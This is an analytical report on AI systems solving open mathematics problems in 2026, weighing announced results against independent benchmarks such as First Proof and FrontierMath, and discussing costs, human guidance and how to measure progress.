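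A model can also pursue options that people consider hopeless. Arul Shankar, another of the nine commentators, read the edited version of the model's reasoning on unit distances. The model spent most of that reasoning trying to build a counterexample to a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. It ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and once it reached the crucial one, it worked methodically toward the proof.

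But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 groups of results in the October release, or 21%, and describe most of the rest as general proofs. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, local smoothing, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP all required general proofs too, so the reason for Gowers's relief doesn't apply to them.

Some counterexamples take more than luck. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to test, but the exotic sphere needed a proof that covers every possible matching. Search can also produce general proofs. For example, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work before it raised the share of zeta zeros proven to lie on the critical line.

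### Did the solutions need new ideas?

Gowers and his research group informally measure how much insight a proof requires by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the reconstruction then takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible sets. Ten bits give about a thousand possibilities and twenty bits about a million, so each additional hint makes the search much longer. A surprising hint should count for more than its length suggests.

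For the unit distance problem, one hint to an expert would be to look for a counterexample. That hint contains only one bit of information, but it would have surprised almost everyone. Another would be to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to use number systems of increasing complexity while keeping certain prime factors bounded in size. The expert might need a few more hints, but Gowers's impression was that the full list would be fairly short.

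In 2011 Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved Erdős's distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances there can be between n points. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians already knew that the existing techniques could never give a lower bound better than about n^(8/9). Guth and Katz reached n/log n by inventing new ones. Andrew Wiles also had to develop many new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, as Physics World notes.

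Such clear evidence that old methods will fail is rare. More often, experts only expect that a problem will need new ideas, and they can be wrong, as they were about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but the model's proof doesn't use one.

Expert opinion changed quickly during 2026. In February Litt said that "every individual result has been vastly overhyped" by parts of the internet. He called the later solution to problem 1196 "reasonably interesting", and the unit distance proof was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. He still told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had tried and missed something, but he guessed that such cases would prove "not that rare".

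In May, Gowers made a similar bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he later reported that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. After Claude's result on the zeta zeros in August, James Maynard of Oxford said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

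The October release drew much stronger reactions. Frank Calegari called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction". The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

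Specialists also recognized problems they had failed to solve. Xiaolei Wu saw nearly all the major open problems of group theory on the list. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, links to five papers on problems in percolation theory, the study of how fluids or connections spread through random networks. He tried hard to solve those problems in the 1990s and early 2000s, and failed. Such accounts are better evidence of difficulty than a problem's age, because the specialists know what they tried.

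Other judgments make the results sound less impressive. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the unit distance model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* attributes the result to a willingness to assume that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known approaches. It adds, "If a grad student had done that, they would now be a celebrity." The quasi-Riemann paper does prove a new sieve (a tool for isolating numbers such as primes), but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. After the August results, Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*.

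These judgments are compatible with the praise, because a solution can be hard to find even when its ingredients are known. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts about a trick of his own, which replaces one geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two October problems that he said "could not be farther apart". Few people could have known the trick better than Sauer, yet the "deeply creative" solutions stunned him. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also credits the October papers with "clever new ideas".

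The record up to October is therefore strong evidence that AI can find distant connections between existing methods, including some that specialists missed for decades. It is much weaker evidence that AI can build the kind of theory needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

The Riemann proof might change that, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until people understand the 17 million lines of code, they can't say whether the proof contains a major new idea or a very long combination of old ones.

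### How long conjectures usually last

The time people have taken to settle conjectures gives a rough check on whether so many solutions could have come by chance. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people posed and settled them. It estimated what share remained open after a given number of years, counting unsolved conjectures as having lasted at least until the study. The data closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that half of the conjectures on the curve are still open after that time and a quarter after 234 years.

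An exponential curve also means that a conjecture has the same chance of being solved each year, about 0.6%, however old it is. If that is right, a problem's age is little help in judging how close it is to a solution. The solved conjectures weren't unusually old. VP ≠ VNP had been open for 47 years, the unit distance conjecture for 80 and the Riemann hypothesis for 167. It was unusual, though, for them all to be solved within about six months.

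Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, writes that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He argues that before the Riemann proof, it was reasonable to suspect that these conjectures stood out only because AI had solved them, since AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it.

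The Millennium Prize Problems offer a similar safeguard, because the list dates from 2000. A half-life of 117 years implies that mathematicians would solve about one of the seven in 26 years, and they did solve one. Two more were then solved in 2026. If each of the six remaining problems had still had an independent 0.6% chance of being solved each year, the probability of two or more being solved in one year would have been about 1 in 2,000. Even with a half-life of 30 years, it would have been about 1 in 140.

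The half-life is uncertain. AI Impacts warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, which would make the estimate too short. Especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the estimate too long for ordinary open questions. Neither bias is likely large enough to make 2026 look like a normal year. But the half-life depends on how often people attempted the problems as well as how hard the problems were, and in September OpenAI attempted every open Millennium problem at once.

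## How much came from better models, more computing and human help?

OpenAI's attempt on the Millennium problems used far more computing than the ten results it had announced a month earlier, in August. Those results had taken about $2,000 worth of computing altogether. For the Navier–Stokes equations, about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and message each other, worked at once.

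Forecasters need to know whether a success came from a better model, more computing or human help, because these have different limits. A better model has a better chance on every problem, and companies have kept producing better ones. Spending can grow faster, but not for long. A company that raises its budget from $1,000 to $1 million per problem may start solving much harder problems, but repeating that increase would mean spending $1 billion per problem. Expert guidance is even harder to expand, since few people know a given field well enough to guide a model, and training more of them takes years. A result that depended on such an expert is also weak evidence about when AI will do research unaided.

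### What the results cost

Companies usually measure this kind of work in output tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes, including its private reasoning.

| Result | Agents and time | Output tokens | Approximate cost | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results (1 August) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $2,000 in total | Chose the problems; prepared the manuscripts with the model |
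| Zeros on the critical line (10 August) | About 60 sub-agents, 36 hours | 31 million | Not disclosed | Set a harder problem; encouraged Claude; checked the proof |
| Euler blow-up without an outside force (September) | Nearly 100 agents, 50 hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Chose the problem |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up (September) | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | 130 billion | Millions of dollars | Chose the problem; moved agents to it; passed ideas between groups |
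| Typical October result | Usually one agent; computing equal to three hours of ChatGPT Pro | 1 to 20 million | $100 to $1,000 | Chose the problem; usually wrote one prompt |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (October) | Not the standard procedure | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach |

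OpenAI says the August figure covers the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", which makes the average about $200 per result. Willison instead took it to mean that OpenAI had spent up to $2,000 on each problem. The estimate uses the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, although an internal version of Astra did the work. It also leaves out failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, and that it hadn't spent a lot on each problem and could go much further.

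OpenAI used much more computing in September. Its executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems in that effort, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, and the 31 million that Claude used on the zeta zeros would cost only about $1,550. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what its internal model costs to run.

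OpenAI reports that the average October result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot for hard questions. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into the tokens and dollars in the table. They say the average is too low for OpenAI to have used 10,000 agents on each problem. The Navier–Stokes proof took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as a typical October result, even though OpenAI links both to the same internal model.

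A typical October result cost about as much as an August one, so larger budgets per problem probably don't explain why OpenAI announced ten results in August and 372 in October. A better model and a longer list of problems are more likely causes. The Navier–Stokes proof and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis are exceptions, because OpenAI made special efforts to obtain them.

### What people contributed

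In August, Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, left the mathematics to the model. After its first ideas failed, he told it to try again. According to Anthropic, his later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", which seem to have helped because Claude had at first doubted it could make progress.

The ideas came from Claude's sub-agents. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the work of one that ran for about three and a half hours. Another instance of Claude, not a person, had told it which approach to develop. The sub-agent found that the approach did not work, and then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested.

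Claude also did much of the checking and writing. Its sub-agents searched for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. Claude then wrote a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both mathematicians at Anthropic, checked it and wrote a shorter version for experts.

Sumner's encouragement did not require mathematical training, and other users can copy it for free. The same is true of a prompt that, according to Scientific American, OpenAI released with one of its proofs. Its instructions were to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, spend at least eight hours on it, and not give up just because the problem was unsolved. Andrew Sutherland said most of the prompt was meant to get the model to put in the effort. The need for such instructions is no obstacle to solving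 more problems, because a company can write them once and reuse them.

OpenAI's staff intervened more in the Navier–Stokes effort. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that blow-ups occur. They also assigned easier problems, including the Euler equations without an outside force. When nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI says it guided the successful group this way, and that these later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results.

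By this account, people directed the search but did not supply the key steps of the proof. Directing it still took research judgment, since they had to recognize that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look easier. Willison recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on related problems with Claude and Codex for almost a year before their breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's agents needed only days, but they used a stronger model and solved a different version of the Euler problem, so the comparison can't show how much human work the extra computing replaced.

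### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Human expertise seems to have mattered most in the Riemann proof. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

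The suggestion concerns Stepanov's method, which puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation in the simpler setting. The method constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, with each zero counting several times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so it was unclear how to use this trick on the original Riemann hypothesis.

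Alpöge says that ideas from the simpler setting led him and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would do the job of one repeat. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says Claude made dozens of similar contributions.

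Alpöge also learned from a competitor's model, recognizing one argument among OpenAI's results as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. His timeline of the proof starts on 6 October, the day OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and about six weeks before his own announcement. In the later stages, the work moved into an area where he has little expertise, and he says Claude was far ahead of him there.

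Alpöge's and Claude's contributions both look important. Alpöge knew which simpler problem to start from and what to look for in the harder one, and Claude had the technical knowledge to make the plan work. But this account comes from an Anthropic employee who relied on Claude to compile the timeline. Alpöge himself warns that he is paraphrasing Claude's summary in the parts he knows less well.

Sumner's attempt in August offers a rough comparison. Claude had only encouragement then, and it failed to prove the hypothesis. By November it had an expert partner, could draw on OpenAI's new results, and may have been a better model with a larger budget. Any of these differences could explain why it succeeded. Anthropic could learn more by giving the November version of Claude the same request Sumner made, without Alpöge's help.

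People are still needed to explain the proof, though they are using AI for this too. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide is unfinished and rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. Rubinstein also checked Alpöge's Lean files separately and found no errors.

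### Running other models on the same problems

Researchers can separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget by giving an older and a newer model the same problems and the same budget, then raising the budget for both. If the newer model solves more problems at each budget, the model has improved. If both models solve more as the budget rises, more computing also helps.

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark comes closest to separating the effect of a better model from that of more computing. With the same budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two more problems than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved another three with larger budgets and repeated attempts. These differences are too small to establish whether better models or more computing matters more in general.

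Reruns of the ten August problems have been less formal. Alpöge solved five of them with Claude Fable 5: the Connes and Ehrhart conjectures and the problems about arithmetic circuits, quantum repetition and the closest vector. He used a generic prompt and gave the model no help. Fable and Astra found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also mentions that Sol and Fable each proved in an ordinary chat window that non-sofic groups exist.

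The mathematician Elliot Glazer already suspected that Astra is not a large jump beyond Sol, and he thought Alpöge's results supported this. He attributed the August announcement partly to a concerted effort by OpenAI to get the most out of its model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the article, thought the jump was probably substantial, but that OpenAI should have tested Sol on the same problems with a similar budget.

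OpenAI announced those ten problems because Astra had solved them, so Fable's score of five out of ten does not mean that it was half as good as Astra. Even an equally good model would fail on some of them if solving them took some luck. A fair comparison would also include the problems that Astra failed to solve, since Fable might have solved some of those.

Henry Yuen's attempt on the quantum repetition problem is better evidence that models improved, because GPT-5.5 made little progress on the problem and Astra and Fable later succeeded. But the attempt was informal, and nobody has published how much computing each model used.

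OpenAI made a similar comparison during the First Proof test in February, when it gave the same questions to successive versions of a model in training. James Lee, a researcher at the company, said the model solved two questions at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. This is consistent with steady improvement, but OpenAI also got another try at the questions with each later version, sometimes with suggestions from its staff.

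The Navier–Stokes result is even harder to interpret. OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, only four days before the effort began, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. At about the same time, it added agents and gave them the Euler solution. Outsiders can't test these changes one at a time while the model remains unreleased. They don't know, but OpenAI could test, whether a single agent could have found the proof, whether the earlier version would have been enough, and whether 10,000 agents running the public GPT-6 Astra could have done the same.

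### The falling cost of the same performance

Better models also make a given level of performance cheaper. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

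If the cost of solving open problems also fell 13-fold a year, a proof that costs $6.5 million today would cost $500,000 after one year, about $38,000 after two and about $3,000 after three. An ordinary research grant would then cover work that only a few companies can afford now. A result that depends on a huge budget could therefore be an early sign of what cheaper models will do later.

But Epoch AI's estimate comes from benchmark scores, and nobody has shown that the cost of difficult proofs falls at the same rate. It will be hard to measure that rate by running future models on Navier–Stokes, because their training data may include OpenAI's proof. A fair test would need problems of similar difficulty that are still unsolved.

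## Do tests that developers do not control show the same progress?

Independent tests broadly show the same progress. The two main ones are First Proof, run by a group of university mathematicians, and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's family of benchmarks. On both, public models did much better in late 2026 than at the start of the year. But public models trail the companies' internal ones, and neither test could have captured a result like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

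### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas from unpublished research, each with a known proof of at most five pages. *First Proof* (2026) explains that they wanted to know how AI systems do "on their own, without an expert in the loop". They posted their own proofs in encrypted form and revealed them nine days later.

The organizers tried public models on all ten lemmas. The models produced a confident proof for each, but only the proofs of the ninth and tenth were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed, which weakens that success. An archived web page also contained a sketch of a proof of the first lemma, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

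OpenAI ran an internal model on the same lemmas. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the ten proofs were probably correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the figure to at least five, because commentary from the organizers and analysis by other mathematicians had convinced the company that its proof of the second lemma was wrong. OpenAI's staff had suggested strategies, picked the best attempts, and asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented on them. First Proof's rules prohibited human mathematical help, so the figure of five does not reliably measure what the model can prove unaided. Nobody formally graded the entries. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten lemmas, and that some of the proofs were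 nearly impossible to vet.

In the second round, the organizers ran every system themselves. They gave each one ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human input (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They accepted only publicly available models, which excluded Google's Aletheia (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*). OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three university teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check their output.

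Thirty specialists then spent two days at Harvard grading 39 solutions under code names, so that they couldn't tell which system had written each one. (One system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault.) At least two referees read each solution, and it passed if it needed no more than minor corrections. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system.

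| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the models ran | February 2026 | 28 May to 1 June | 2 to 5 October |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Public models without a harness | 2 of 10 | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Best harness | None tested by the organizers | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |
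| Cost of OpenAI's public model | Not reported | $117 | $36 |

*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives ranges for the second round because a few grades were borderline. ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, was the best harness in both later rounds. In June it let ChatGPT consult other models, including Claude and Gemini.

The mathematicians who contributed the second-round problems recorded in advance how hard they thought each one was, which allows a rough comparison with people. One problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, had taken three specialists four or five weeks, and one system solved it with a different method that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of MIT had spent about two weeks on a geometry problem, using a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers,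 told Nature that the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder, but she thought they were further from the published literature.

Another problem, which Richard Schwartz of Brown University adapted from a conjecture he had already proved in print, supports her view. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof, and some copied his wording and even his labels without citing him. Schwartz had expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, so these solutions are only modest evidence of research-level reasoning.

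The time allowed also made a large difference. In April the organizers tried several models, including GPT-5.5 at its higher settings, on the candidate problems with a 30-minute limit. None solved any of the ten problems that ended up in the test. A month later ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, from the same generation, solved about half.

First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own, while ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine. ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Wrong answers now lost points. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's entry, a harness for Claude Opus 5.5, left some problems unanswered. A harness for Kimi K3, an open-weight model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved nothing. Reviewers judged it generally less capable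 than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model ten months earlier.

Each round has only ten problems, so ProofCouncil's gain since June could be chance. A system that solves 70% of such problems in the long run would still solve at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. The rise from two to seven for public models without a harness is harder to attribute to chance. If the true success rate had been the same in both rounds, a rise at least that large would appear about 3.5% of the time.

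*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because the problems and the scoring both changed. Proofs were longer in later rounds, which suggests that the problems got harder. If so, the scores understate the improvement.

First Proof accepts money from AI companies, including unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The organizers say that none of it pays the editors or directors. The people who wrote the second-round problems also had to promise not to work for AI companies during the project. The workload is a bigger constraint, because every new system needs another set of expert readers.

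### FrontierMath questions with known answers

The original FrontierMath benchmark contains hundreds of unpublished questions whose answers a computer can check. A typical question takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI divides the questions into four tiers, with Tier 4 the hardest.

Scores on these questions rose before most of the famous results. The best score at the launch in November 2024 was under 2%, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro answered six Tier 4 questions correctly, or 13%, in a 2025 run. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored about 88%.

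The scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the questions. On 12 June it corrected 135 questions and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Eight months earlier, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI had mentioned known errors in only 2% of the questions and had allowed for 10% to be cautious. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so some of the old scores were too low.

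But the errors explain only part of the rise. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private questions, after Epoch AI fixed 12 and removed 7. Even if GPT-5 Pro had correctly answered all 12 of the fixed questions, in addition to the six it got credit for, it would have scored 18 out of 41, or 44%, which is half of Fable 5's score.

OpenAI paid for this benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 questions that existed in 2025. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro answered 3 of the 28 questions that OpenAI could see (11%) and 5 of the 20 that it couldn't (25%). These samples are small, but they show no sign that OpenAI used its access to cheat. The June record belongs to a model from Anthropic, which doesn't have that access.

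### FrontierMath problems that nobody had solved

In January 2026 Epoch AI started a second collection, Open Problems, with 14 questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The contributors estimated that between 2 and 100 mathematicians had made a serious attempt at each. They also guessed that the person best placed to solve a problem would need between a week and ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving it, though they admitted these guesses might be little better than noise.

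Epoch AI places each problem in one of four tiers before anyone solves it. A "Moderately Interesting" problem connects to broader questions but isn't a priority for any large research program. A "Solid Result" would please a strong researcher in the area. Most people in a broad field such as number theory would notice a "Major Advance", and most mathematicians in any field would want to hear about a "Breakthrough".

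A computer program called a verifier checks the answers. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular symmetry, known as M23. Such a polynomial is easy to check but extremely hard to find.

When the collection opened, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier versions with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that they "don't show much promise" on the unsolved problems themselves. Sometimes they recognized that a problem was open and gave up.

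The first solution came a few months later, in the spring, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved it at least some of the time when Epoch AI ran them. Models from three companies had therefore reached this level at about the same time, which a single announcement could not have shown.

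Epoch AI had rated the problem Moderately Interesting, the lowest tier, but removed it in July after deciding in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. Epoch AI now requires problems in that tier to be at least ten years old.

The collection grew to 50 problems in July, and harder ones were soon solved. In August a team of mathematicians working with AI found an M23 polynomial, a result Epoch AI had classed as a Major Advance. The same month an Anthropic researcher reported that three people and Claude had built a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

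Epoch AI at first credited the M23 solution to humans and the Hadamard matrix provisionally to AI. One of the M23 authors said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. In September, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label, applied it to several problems, and suggested counting them as AI solutions in any two-way comparison. The number of AI solutions therefore depends partly on this rule. Epoch AI doesn't publish a percentage for each model, because it retires a problem once someone solves it.

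The need for a verifier limits what this collection can measure. A program can check an object such as the M23 polynomial, but usually not a proof that something is true in every case. Nor can the program confirm that no suitable object exists, and Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. Verifiers can also be faulty, and Epoch AI dropped two problems in July for that reason. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but as of September only OpenAI had done so. OpenAI must tell Epoch AI about any success, but it can make unlimited failed attempts in private.

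FrontierMath Erdős avoids several of these difficulties by requiring Lean proofs. In the first run, in August, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems, which is compatible with a true solve rate from about 0.4% to 10%. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

The repeated attempts are better evidence that Astra was stronger. Adamczewski and Bloom report that it solved the same two conjectures in all eight further attempts, for less than $300 per attempt, though some used a different set-up. The other four models each tried both conjectures once and solved neither.

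Astra could also do more than its official score suggests. Its public price turned out to be about twice what Epoch AI had assumed, so its attempts had run well past the $300 limit. Epoch AI therefore excluded a third solution, which had cost $405 and disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The score may also understate Astra's ability because everything had to be written in Lean.

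OpenAI's October release accounts for many of the 17 conjectures solved by 29 October. By Thomas Bloom's rough estimate, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber before August. The 68 conjectures are not all separate tests, since three are rival answers to one question about coloring the plane and seven concern a single type of number set.

A quarter of the benchmark's conjectures were no longer open within two months of its launch. Epoch AI proposes comparing future models only on conjectures that were still open when those models' training data ended. This prevents models from repeating published proofs, but leaves fewer, and probably harder, problems.

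### Whether the tests gave advance warning

| Date | Independent result | Announcements around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 Pro: 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mistaken claim about ten Erdős problems (October) |
| January and February 2026 | Open Problems: none solved; First Proof: public models 2 of 10 | Erdős problem 728 |
| June 2026 | First Proof: best system 6 or 7 of 10; Tier 4: about 88% | Unit distance conjecture (20 May) |
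| 1 September 2026 | FrontierMath Erdős: 2 of 68 | Ten results (1 August); Navier–Stokes (8 September) |
| Early October 2026 | First Proof: best system 9 of 10 | 722 manuscripts (6 October) |

Test scores rose over the same period as the announcements. Tier 4 gave the earliest warning, because models could answer most of its questions by June, before the ten results of August. But with scores at 88%, it has little room left to measure further progress. The later tests came too close to the announcements to give much warning. First Proof finished its October run one day before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, and published the scores eight days after the release.

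Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of this increase may come from new disclosure norms, but developers don't control this evidence, and it predates the October release.

When Epoch AI published the first FrontierMath Erdős scores on 1 September, it described AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon". Five weeks later OpenAI announced hundreds of results, including about 234 full solutions. That number need not reflect a sudden change, because even a low solve rate gives many solutions when the set of problems is large. On 4,000 problems, a rate of 3% would give about 120 solutions, and the 7% that Astra reached with larger budgets and repeated attempts would give about 290.

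The agreement is partly luck. OpenAI used a stronger internal model and didn't require Lean proofs, and its problems may have been easier or harder than Bloom's. The uncertainty in Astra's official score alone means the predicted number of solutions could be anywhere from about 15 to 400. Still, although nobody outside OpenAI knew on 1 September that it was about to try 4,000 problems, a forecaster who had known could have predicted a large batch of solutions using only independent evidence.

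The tests were much less useful for predicting which problems AI would solve. First Proof limits the length of the known proof, so it never included a problem thought to need hundreds of pages. Open Problems could have accepted a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof of it. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, one of the collection's editors, made this point in comments that Epoch AI published with the benchmark. He expected at least one dramatic AI result within a year, but thought that AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The results on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis were not counterexamples or rare objects.

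The collection did include a question that amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the year's famous problems. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture in December. Epoch AI had therefore identified the problem as worth watching before AI solved it, but its inclusion did not indicate when that would happen.

Independent tests also lag behind the companies' best systems, because testers usually work with public models. In February OpenAI's internal model solved about five First Proof lemmas with some human help, while public models solved two. By June a public OpenAI model could solve four or five similar problems without help. That suggests a lag of up to four months, although the problems were different and nobody formally graded the February proofs.

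## Can a rate of progress be read from the sequence?

The announcements can be dated to the day, but calculating a rate also requires a measure of progress, and nobody agrees on one. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI's progress on unsolved mathematics had "compounded rapidly" since mid-2025, which suggests exponential growth, but a list of events can't establish that without a scale for measuring progress. Forecasters could count the solved problems, track the hardest one solved so far, repeat a fixed test, or use an index that combines many tests.

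### Counting problems and ranking them

Counting the results announced each month is the simplest way to estimate a rate of progress, but it works worst. The main announcements contained 11 results in August 2026, 1 in September, 373 in October and 3 in November. A forecaster who compared August with October would conclude that monthly output was doubling every 12 days. In November output fell by 99%, although that month's results included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A monthly count measures ability only if the problems are about equally hard, the number of attempts stays the same, and developers publish solutions soon after finding them.

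Weighting each problem by its age doesn't help much, because the total still depends mostly on how many problems are counted. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) gives a total of 26,000 years of waiting, "answered or claimed in nineteen months". If the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release concerned problems that were 50 years old on average, that one release would contribute 18,600 years.

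Tracking the hardest problem solved so far avoids this, because more easy solutions don't change the record. Many accounts of the year measure progress this way. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that people mocked AI models a few years ago because they couldn't reliably multiply, and links to a paper from May 2023. The next milestones are Olympiad gold in July 2025 and the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a similar progression from arithmetic to school contests to open problems.

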